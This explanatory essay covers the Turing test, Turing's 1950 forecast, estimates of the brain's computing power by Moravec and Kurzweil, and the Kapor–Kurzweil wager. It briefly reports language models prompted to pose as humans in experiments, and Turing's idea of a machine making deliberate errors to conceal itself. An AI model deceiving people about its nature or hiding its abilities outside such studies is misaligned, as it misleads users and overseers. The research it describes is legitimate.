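# Will machines pass the Turing test by 2030, and what do estimates of the brain's computing power tell us?

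## The imitation game, Turing's forecast and the units of computing power

In the Turing test, a judge communicating only by text tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as the "imitation game" and offered it as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The test they agreed on lasts two hours, while most experiments so far have allowed a few minutes.

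Part of the case for dates like 2029 was that cheap computers would by then match the computing power of the human brain. Turing had already tied his own date to the size of machines and given figures, so his paper is the place to start on both the test and computing power.

### The game of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a third player, the judge, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge knows them only as X and Y, sends them typed questions, and must then say which is the man. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly and may lie, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, though telling the judge that she is the woman does not help, because the man can type the same thing.

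He then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. Turing had the players type their answers to hide their looks and voices, because he wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. The judge can ask about nearly any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. He later explains that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

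The machine's success is therefore judged by comparison with the man's. If judges mistook the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine would have to cause about 40 mistakes in 100 games. Copeland (2004), in his introduction to Turing's paper, says the man–woman game is part of the protocol for scoring the test, disagreeing with Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who thought it a red herring. Experimenters have mostly used a fixed mark of 50% or 70% correct identifications instead of this comparison. An exception is *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 37 trials of each game to obtain Turing's baseline.

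Some commentators have taken the substitution literally and concluded that the machine must pass for a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, and the textual evidence mostly supports him. A few pages later Turing gives the part of B to a man, and in 1952 he spoke of a machine that tries to "pretend to be a man". Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four different pairings of A and B in the paper (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and man, machine and machine) and infers that Turing was varying a thought experiment and never meant to lay down a procedure. The paper does leave much of the procedure unspecified, including the number of judges and games. But Turing also wrote that the only "really satisfactory support" for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves reads that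 as rhetoric to promote research on learning machines, but it seems at least as plausible that Turing expected somebody to run the experiment and had not worked out the details.

### Three parties or two

A test with one judge, one human and one machine is now usually called a three-party test. The human and the machine are the witnesses, and the machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. A judge who guesses at random gives the machine a win rate of 50%. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and must say whether it is human or machine.

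Turing used both forms. In 1950 he remarked that the game without player B resembles an oral examination, which teachers use to check whether a pupil understands something or has merely learnt it by heart. In a 1952 radio discussion he described a version in which a jury questions one hidden contestant, either a human or a machine. He had already described a related game, based on chess, in a 1948 report. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) interprets the chess game as one in which the human comes to resemble the machine, since a narrow task can make human play mechanical.

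Whether a test has two or three parties affects what a score means. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give several reasons to think the three-party test is harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine directly with a real person, whereas a judge in a two-party test has only a mental picture of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. In a two-party test, a trusting judge could pass every machine by calling every witness human, and a suspicious judge could fail every witness, including the real people.

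A 50% win rate is a natural benchmark in a three-party test, where it means that judges, taken together, did no better than chance. In a two-party test 50% is rather arbitrary, because judges sometimes mistake real people for machines. If judges call real people human two times in three, a machine that they call human half the time would still be doing worse than people do. The machine's score is therefore hard to interpret without the human score.

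### The fifty-year forecast

Turing's best-known prediction is in the sixth section of the paper, before he answers objections. He wrote that in about fifty years (around 2000), people would be able to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the game so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. The capacity is in bits, because he defines it as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in.

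This is a prediction about the state of the art at a certain date. Turing's criterion for success is the comparison with the man–woman game, which he had stated eight pages earlier. The two are easy to confuse. Jim Gray, a database researcher, defined the Turing test in *What Next?* (1999) as building a computer that wins the imitation game at least 30% of the time, and the organisers of a 2014 event announced a pass on the same basis. Temtsin and colleagues call the 2014 announcement a misinterpretation, and Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, likewise say that the five minutes and the 70% belong to a separate prediction. Gonçalves plausibly suggests that the mistake persists because the forecast is the most specific of the versions in Turing's paper, so people who wanted to stage a test took their numbers from it.

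Turing's forecast amounts to a win rate of 30% or more. Judges who are right 70% of the time still do much better than chance, so a machine could fulfil the prediction even if most judges identified it correctly. Turing set the five-minute limit only for the prediction, not for the game itself. A five-minute trial is therefore a fair test of his forecast but a much weaker test of whether a machine meets his criterion.

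### How Turing tied the date to storage

The figure of 10^9 binary digits comes from a short calculation near the end of the paper. Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he favoured the lower values. He believed that only a very small fraction of this capacity was used for higher kinds of thinking, and that most of it probably held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if satisfactory play needed more than 10^9, "at any rate against a blind man", since the machine would not then have to match a lifetime of visual memories. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9. The Manchester machine of the time had a capacity of about 165,000, and he considered 10^7 practicable with existing techniques.

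Turing was not worried about speed. The parts of existing machines comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought this margin would probably cover any losses of speed. He was comparing individual parts, but a brain has billions of nerve cells working at once, which is a large part of why later writers counted total operations per second instead.

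Turing wrote that the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". He said he produced about a thousand digits of programme a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to roughly 1.1 × 10^9 digits, so his estimate amounts to filling the whole store by hand. He found this unattractive and proposed instead to build a simple machine, something like a child's mind, and teach it.

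Turing's hardware forecast was largely accurate. A store of 10^9 binary digits is 125 megabytes, and *Variations of the Turing Test* (2009) notes that personal computers with about that much main memory became common around the end of the millennium. Machines still could not converse as well as he had predicted. The best result the paper cites, as of 2009, came from a program called Elbot, which had convinced 3 of 12 judges that it was human. This counts against predicting a date from hardware trends, although it may show only that Turing's figure of 10^9 was too low.

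### "At least 100 years"

Turing gave a much longer estimate about fifteen months after the paper came out, in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Turing Archive's entry for *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* dates the discussion to 14 and 23 January 1952. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes the exchange from the surviving script in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". That means 2052 or later, more than twenty years after the deadline of the Kapor–Kurzweil wager.

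Proudfoot uses the remark to dismiss as a myth the idea that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. She is right if passing means withstanding unrestricted questioning. But Turing did make the 1950 forecast, and the simplest way to reconcile it with the remark is that they concern tests of different difficulty. The forecast set a low bar, with three judges in ten mistaken after five minutes of questioning. This may not be the whole explanation, since the 1950 game didn't bar any questions either. Turing may just have become more cautious. Archibald Clow, a BBC producer who met him in 1950, suspected that a bad reception for the paper had made him "excessively cautious".

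Turing took a similar tone in a letter to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley in about June 1951. He told her that the difference between brains and machines was largely a matter of quantity, but that a machine would probably need far more storage than anyone then had, and "possibly more than we shall ever have". Gonçalves, who prints the letter, shows that Turing was discussing how to calculate the behaviour of nerve cells, a more demanding task than keeping up a conversation, so the letter does not contradict the figure of 10^9. Turing added that there might one day be enough capacity but still no suitable programme.

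### Units of computing power

Turing counted storage. Most later arguments about hardware and the brain count speed, and they use two units for it.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these that a computer performs each second. The older unit is MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which the roboticist Hans Moravec used to compare computers with brains. An instruction need not be arithmetic. One of Turing's examples, "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302", is arithmetic, but another, "if position 4505 contains 0, go next to the instruction in position 6707", only determines which instruction the machine follows next. Both count towards MIPS, so there is no fixed conversion rate between the two units, and conversions in this literature are approximate.

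Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys, and the doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Suppose a $2,000 computer performs 10^13 FLOP/s. Its price-performance is 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar. If that figure doubles every two years, $2,000 will buy 32 times as much computing power after ten years (five doublings), or 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If matching a brain takes 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 times the original computer's performance, a $2,000 computer will reach that level after about ten doublings, or twenty years. If the requirement were ten times larger, it would take almost seven years longer.

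If computing power grows exponentially at a steady rate, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by years rather than centuries, so a hardware-based forecast can use very rough figures. The forecast still assumes that this growth will continue and that a lack of computing power is what has kept machines from passing the test.

By the same arithmetic, Turing's forecast looks modest, because storage had to double only about once every four years to get from the Manchester machine's 165,000 binary digits to 10^9 in fifty years. Gray credited Turing with a "counting argument" from the capacity of the brain. He expected a machine to pass the test within fifty years of 1999, partly because he thought computers were close to matching simple brains. But Gray counted operations per second as well as storage, whereas Turing thought his machines were probably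 already fast enough.

### Language models

The machines in recent Turing tests are mostly language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. The "405B" in LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that Jones and Bergen tested, refers to its 405 billion parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the model, which means giving it a great deal of text and adjusting the numbers so that its predictions improve. The total number of operations this takes is the training compute. Running the finished model takes further computing for every token it writes, but a desktop computer might be able to run a model that it could never have trained.

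A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, usually some instructions followed by the conversation so far. Jones and Bergen used two prompts in their experiments. In the plainer one, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and they gave it some background such as recent news. The other was a persona prompt, which also assigned the model a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and writes in slang.

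## The case that hardware would bring a pass by 2030

Turing was not worried about the speed of computers. Moravec, who later worked at Carnegie Mellon University, came to a different view in the early 1970s, when he was trying to make a computer see. His mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time, and he inferred that the work of a whole nervous system lay much further off. Kurzweil later based his forecasts on similar reasoning. At its strongest, the argument they share goes like this:

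1. The brain does a finite amount of computing.
2. Researchers can estimate that amount, at least roughly.
3. Cheap machines will reach it in the 2020s.
4. Once researchers have such machines, the software will follow within a few years.
5. So a machine will converse as a human does by about 2029.

The date in the conclusion comes from Kurzweil. Moravec expected the hardware before 2030 but allowed more time for machines to match people at everything. The first premise seems the safest, since it requires only that some program on some computer could do what a brain does. The next section gives Kapor's reasons for betting against Kurzweil. Later sections test the speed of actual desktop machines and the claim that software follows hardware. They also cover the Turing tests run so far and the rules of the wager, because the conclusion depends on what counts as conversing like a human.

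### Moravec's retina

Moravec needed a piece of the nervous system whose job programmers had already reproduced. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because anatomists understood it well and robot-vision programs did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (a motion). The retina processes about ten images a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for one comparable detection:

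10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Two years later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) did the calculation by weight. He put a gram of brain tissue at about 50,000 MIPS, so 1,500 grams come to 75 million MIPS, the equivalent of 75,000 retinas. He rounded this up to "almost 100 million" and called the whole step a "risky extrapolation". His papers also give different sizes for the retina. In 1998 he described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a full square centimetre at that thickness would make the brain only 30,000 times larger. In 2000 he made it two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre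 thick, which makes the brain just under 50,000 times larger. An error of a factor of three matters little to the argument, because it is less than two doublings of computing power.

The assumption that the rest of the brain computes about as much per cubic centimetre as the retina is harder to check. Moravec estimated that efficient programs could do the brain's job with 100 million MIPS, but he did not claim that this was enough to simulate the brain cell by cell. It allows each of 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions per second, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a neuron that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that second. He supposed that a program could imitate the combined output of about a thousand neurons at a time. Programmers had done something like this for edge detection, but not for holding a conversation.

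Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at roughly 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took the near-equal match as support for the estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If the retina calculation had produced a brain estimate ten times higher, a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

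He also estimated the brain's memory. If each of its 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for every MIPS. Computers had had about the same ratio of memory to speed throughout their history. The agreement is suggestive, although the byte per synapse was a guess. The memory estimate equals 8 × 10^14 binary digits, the unit Turing used, which is near the top of the range Turing cited in 1950.

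### How the estimate grew and the date stayed put

The retina figure of 1998 was Moravec's third estimate of the brain's computing power. He recounted the history in 2004:

| When he made it | Basis | Operations per second | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain, compared with computer circuits | 10^12 | A few billion dollars, in about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
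| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, says he switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The older method was also sensitive to the counts he chose. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would put the whole brain at only 10^12 instructions per second. He must have used other counts in the 1980s to get 10^13.

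Between his second and third estimates, Moravec raised the computing requirement tenfold and lowered the assumed price tenfold. The forecast now required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, yet the date hardly moved. Moravec attributed this to data from the 1990s that showed the cost of computing falling faster than before. Two large revisions that cancel out are a little suspicious, but he gave a separate reason for each.

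His date depended at least as much on how fast computers improved as on the brain's computing power. In 2000 he wrote that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak, a gap of about twenty doublings. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, as it had in the 1990s, the gap would close in 2019. If it doubled every eighteen months, as in the 1980s, the gap would close in 2029, and if it doubled every two years, as it had earlier, in 2039.

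### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec's estimates were unpopular in the AI laboratories. His adviser John McCarthy, who had named the field, wrote that existing computers were good enough and that researchers lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Many of Moravec's colleagues also argued that human-level machines might be centuries away, since machines had barely matched insects after half a century of work.

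Moravec replied that for thirty of those years the field had not had better computers to work with. General computer power grew about a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because budgets per machine fell as fast as the price of computing. Researchers replaced their computers with cheaper ones that were no faster. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put the price of the machines available to AI researchers at about $10 million each in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 later in that decade. Around 1990 the machines' price stopped falling, and the power available to a single program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

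Results improved over the same years. At 1 MIPS, vision programs could track a white line; at 10, they could follow a complex grey patch; and at 100, they could follow a road. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. This suggests why better software might follow from faster hardware, since a faster computer can learn from data what a programmer would otherwise have to write.

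Even so, much besides computer speed changed in the 1990s, so better results after 1990 could have had several causes. Chess is better evidence because the hardware available for it kept improving. IBM and other companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily from beginner's level in 1956 to world champion in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Comparing chess with the rest of AI in the same decades is close to a natural experiment. But chess suits machines that search through legal moves, and conversation has no such list to search.

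### Why $1,000

In 1998 the largest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec estimated that they were within a factor of 100 of a human brain's computing power, and he expected supercomputers to have more than enough by about 2008. He still did not expect human-level AI by then, because he thought nobody would use a "rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to imitate one person when millions of real people were available and physicists had better uses for it. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he took to mean a "brain" at about $1,000. His forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 follows from that price.

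Moravec saw that training a robot would take more computing power than running it. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), he imagined factories in which supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would process large training sets and produce settings to copy into many robots. Developers of language models now work in much the same way.

Copying also weakens the case for using $1,000 as the price threshold. Moravec pictured one large machine standing in for one person, but a company that can sell the same trained model to millions of people has good reason to pay for very expensive computers. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), put corporate investment in AI at $189 billion for 2022. A first pass of the Turing test takes only one machine, at whatever price somebody will pay, so the $1,000 mark is a better guide to when such machines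 would become common than to when the first one would pass.

### Kurzweil's estimates

Kurzweil also used $1,000 of computing as his yardstick, but he estimated the brain's power differently. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he put it at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He started from about a hundred trillion connections between neurons, working simultaneously, and his total implies 200 calculations per second for each. He repeated the figure in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about twenty years.

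In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used 10^16, which he described as enough for a "functional simulation" of all the brain's regions, meaning one that reproduces what each region does. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives 10^19 calculations per second for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection. He calculated this by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each, 10^2 transactions per second and 10^3 calculations per transaction.

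To find a date, he fitted a curve to twentieth-century computers. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil had written in Scientific American that speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He also offered a theoretical reason. Suppose that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both then grow exponentially, and if the resources spent on computing also grow exponentially, the result is a double exponential. The mathematics is sound, but the two proportionalities are assumptions.

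The curve reaches 10^16 in 2023 and 10^19 only eight or nine years later, so using the thousandfold larger estimate would not have delayed the forecast by much. Kurzweil's schedule also left several years between the arrival of the hardware and a machine passing the test. In a timeline of his forecasts in the German magazine Computerwoche, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in 2020 and a thousand times the power of a human brain by 2030.

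By 2024 Kurzweil had lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 calculations per second, a hundredth of his 2005 figure and the same as Moravec's 1998 estimate, but he kept the 2029 date he had given in 1999. He reports that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. His curve implied an increase of about 220,000 times, roughly twenty times more. If the curve was right about 2005, that shortfall would have delayed the $1,000 machine with 10^16 calculations per second from 2023 to about 2029, given his reported doubling of price-performance about every sixteen months. That would have left no time for software. The lower brain estimate more than makes up for the shortfall. It may well be the better estimate, but the hardware forecast looks successful partly because Kurzweil revised the target.

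### Where the software was to come from

According to Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, Kurzweil thought developers could create the software for strong AI only once they had fast enough computers, so he predicted brain-like hardware in 2020 and human-level AI in 2030. Dettmers sees a precedent in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Researchers had solid ideas for it in the 1990s, but their computers were too slow to use them. Progress came quickly once researchers began running the networks on graphics processors.

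Moravec expected the software to come in small steps. Evolution had produced intelligence through a long series of animals that could each survive, and he thought engineers could do the same with robots that were each useful in their own right, from lizard-like machines at 5,000 MIPS through mouse-like and monkey-like ones to human-like ones at 100 million. He wrote that this route "demands no great theories or insights", but he did not expect it to be quick. In 1998 he pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem-proving were in the foothills, and social interaction was on one of the highest peaks, which he expected the flood to cover within another half century. That points to the 2040s for the skill most needed to pass a Turing test, well after his date for the hardware.

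Kurzweil's earlier date depends on getting the software sooner, by reverse-engineering the brain. In his essay for the wager, *A Wager on the Turing Test: Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. Elsewhere that year he compared this work to the Human Genome Project, admitted that it was at an earlier stage, and cited the researcher Lloyd Watts, who had reverse-engineered the human auditory system. He made the same case in a 2005 book. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of that book by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, quotes him as writing that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that understanding the software of intelligence is "even more critical". He expected that understanding to arrive in time because the resolution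 of scanning tools and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year.

AI Impacts objects that this shows only that the software will develop fast in some sense. Kurzweil never estimated how many years the remaining work would take or compared its pace with that of hardware, so his readers cannot tell whether it would be finished by 2029. The objection seems right, because databases of brain scans could double every year without neuroscientists' understanding of how the brain produces language growing as fast.

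The language models that have since done well in Turing tests came from training large networks to predict text, not from reverse-engineering the brain. This is closer to Moravec's picture of big machines learning from big training sets. Kurzweil's date may therefore turn out right even though his 2002 essay was wrong about the method. In 2024 he pointed out that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s while he was drafting the book, but agreed with his date of 2029 by May 2022. He credited the shift to surprising progress in AI, especially in language models, so the forecasters' agreement with him does not independently support the argument from the brain's computing power.

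## The case that no machine would pass by then

When Kapor bet against Kurzweil, he argued that people draw on the experience of living when they talk, that computers have no such experience, and that a good judge would expose the lack of it. He did not dispute Kurzweil's hardware forecasts, and *Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002) never mentions the speed of computers. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves raised a different objection. They thought that hardware would keep improving but that scientists' understanding of the mind, which the software depended on, would not improve as fast.

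### Kapor's argument

Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. A judge in a Turing test can also ask about art, friendships or the witness's past, and request unusual analogies between them. Kapor suspected that people who expected computers to manage this underestimated what humans can do.

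He then said that human conversation depends on people having bodies, perceiving and acting on their surroundings, having emotions that shape what they can think, and being aware of themselves. Computers have no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness, so he thought they could not have human experiences, which he also considered the basis of memory and identity. He concluded that a computer "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it" if the judge asks about these things.

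Kapor also didn't think a machine could make up for this by reading. As he understood it, Kurzweil planned to feed the machine scanned books. Kapor answered that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit: they can't fully put it into words and never write it down. He thought a machine that had read a whole library would seem like a kind of savant, and that a judge would easily tell it from an ordinary person.

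Kapor also questioned the comparison between brains and computers. Kurzweil wanted to copy the algorithms of each brain region, but nobody had shown that running algorithms is all a brain does when a person is conscious. Kapor's main example was the endocrine system, which releases the hormones that regulate emotion and, through emotion, thought. He expected scientists to drop the computer metaphor eventually, and he cited earlier metaphors that described the heart as a pump and the brain as a telephone switchboard. The heart is a poor example, since it really is a pump. Some cognitive scientists are also dissatisfied with the computer metaphor, though they have not agreed on a replacement. The wager doesn't depend on whether the metaphor is right, because a program might converse convincingly without working like a brain.

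Most of these points are not tied to a date, but Kapor's history of overconfidence in AI is. In the 1950s programs began to play draughts and prove geometry theorems, and researchers expected further successes that did not come. In the 1980s investors backed companies that promised expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists. The programs were fragile outside narrow fields, and the companies failed.

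### Kurzweil's replies to Kapor

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil accepted several of Kapor's premises. On bodies, he replied only that machines would have them too, real or virtual. In his opening statement, published with Kapor's on the Long Bets page *Bet 1* (2002), he had also said that a body is easier to imitate than a brain. Neither man considered that a machine might do well without a body, as language models have in short tests.

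He also agreed that emotion is at least as basic as thought. He called responding to it the most complex thing people do and made it the main target of reverse-engineering. He was optimistic because researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. That is weak evidence that emotion can be modelled, because researchers may well have started with the easier regions.

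Kurzweil answered the point about hormones by arguing that the endocrine system is far simpler than the brain and carries little information per second. This is a good reason to think that hormones add little to the computing a machine would need. They could still matter a lot to what people say, since a simple signal can change a person's mood.

Kurzweil's best reply, about self-awareness, separated what a conscious being can do, such as describe itself and its relations with others, from whether it has any inner experience. The Turing test measures only performance, so a machine without inner experience could still pass. He could have made the same argument about bodies, because the judge sees only what a witness types, not whether it has a body.

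Kurzweil agreed with Kapor about expert systems and thought that much criticism of AI was really criticism of that one method. He expected future machines to recognise patterns using parallel, self-organising methods modelled on the brain. This is a fair answer to Kapor's historical argument, since other methods need not fail because one did. Kurzweil also offered it as an answer to the complaint about the computer metaphor, but Kapor doubted that mental activity is information processing of any kind, and a different sort of computer would not remove that doubt. Kurzweil conceded that the brain works partly by analogue methods, but thought that engineers could reproduce them. He also thought that the size of the nervous system was enough to explain human behaviour, without any extra ingredient that machines must lack.

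Kurzweil's argument about memory and identity made his own side of the bet harder to win. A machine that talks about its past has to invent one to pass, because the truth would reveal that it is a machine. He observed that most people would struggle to keep up a convincing invented history, and inferred that a machine would need to surpass human intelligence to pass as human.

Kurzweil's final argument was that technology is accelerating. He said the next thirty years would bring 140 years of progress at the 2002 rate. He seems to have got this number by doubling the rate every decade and counting each decade at the rate reached by its end (20 + 40 + 80). Smooth doubling would give about 100 years. Kapor's premises don't depend on either figure, because he doubted that computers could ever have the relevant experience, however quickly they improved.

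### Learning about bodily life from text

Kurzweil considered the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling. He replied that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by observing human interaction over the web. His opening statement had described a plan in which researchers would first build a system by reverse-engineering the brain and then educate it. The system would read all of human literature and millions of websites only after it had mastered basic language.

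Language models reverse that order by learning language itself from text, along with most of what they can say about pain, food or tiredness. Neither man made this possibility central to his case, though Kapor came closer to discussing it when he argued that learning from books would fail.

Kapor was probably right that most knowledge of physical life is tacit, but tacit knowledge helps a judge only if it affects what a witness types. If people cannot put into words how they balance on a bicycle, the human witness cannot type it either. Other people have already written many times about the things a witness could say about cycling, such as how a bicycle wobbles at low speed or how a grazed knee stings, and a model can learn from that writing. It can also pick up regularities that no writer set out to explain. Perhaps no book lists everything that is too hot to hold, but in many stories someone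 drops a pan or blows on soup, and a program predicts the next words better if it has learnt which things burn.

Some questions remain hard for a machine that has only read. A judge can invent a physical situation that nobody has described and ask how it would feel or, as the cognitive scientist Robert French proposed, probe associations that people have without noticing. A person can answer from experience, but the model has to extrapolate from text. Language models have passed tests of five and fifteen minutes, so such questions do not seem to have reliably exposed them in that time. But Kapor had in mind a determined judge, and the wager's rules allow two hours.

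### Allen and Greaves on software

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) responds to a larger forecast than the one in the wager. Kurzweil expected the "singularity", the point at which ever smarter machines outrun all human capabilities, by 2045. Allen and Greaves thought it might happen one day but would take far longer. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs their argument, starting from the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Researchers could get the software by understanding the brain scientifically, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves expected all three to be slow.

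Allen and Greaves based this mainly on what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories, so each step in understanding tends to be harder than the one before. Hardware has improved in the opposite way, with each generation of chips helping engineers to design the next. They added that major discoveries come irregularly and can't be scheduled. Examples from brain science include neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself, and long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons through use.

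Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already argued that even a good scan leaves out how the parts behave, and that a model will not run without that information. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared this to bird flight, which could not be simulated from a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy alone. Their argument seems right about a scan that records only structure, though researchers might measure how neurons behave without a theory of thought.

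As for building intelligence from scratch, they pointed to how narrow the programs of 2011 were. A chess program could not use its skill in other games, and a medical program with detailed knowledge of the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. Language models can easily make that inference, so at least this example is out of date.

Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer criticisms of this kind, including the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". He also attacked the claim by Allen and his co-author that evolution had precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. Kling quotes this claim at length in *The Complexity Brake*.

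Kurzweil had already made the case against that claim in his 2002 statement for the wager. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, or 23 million after removing the repetition. He estimated that describing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take a million times more information than the genome holds. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection. It specifies procedures that wire the brain partly at random, and experience then adjusts the wiring.

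This is a good argument against the idea that evolution designed each circuit separately. It is a weaker argument that scientists will soon understand the brain, because a short set of instructions can produce behaviour that takes decades to explain. It better supports a way round the complexity brake. If a brain comes from a fairly compact design plus a great deal of learning, engineers might write a compact learning program and let training supply the rest, without understanding the result in detail, which is roughly what developers of language models have done.

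AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had given too little support for their claims about rates of progress. Knowing that progress is slow and the goal is distant is not enough to predict whether researchers will reach it by a given year. AI Impacts had similarly faulted Kurzweil for not estimating how long the software would take. Neither side had a measure of software progress comparable to operations per second per dollar.

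### What would refute the sceptics

People who doubt that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 may claim that no machine could ever pass, that none will pass by then, or that hardware growth isn't evidence either way. Kapor's essay has elements of all three claims, but each needs different evidence.

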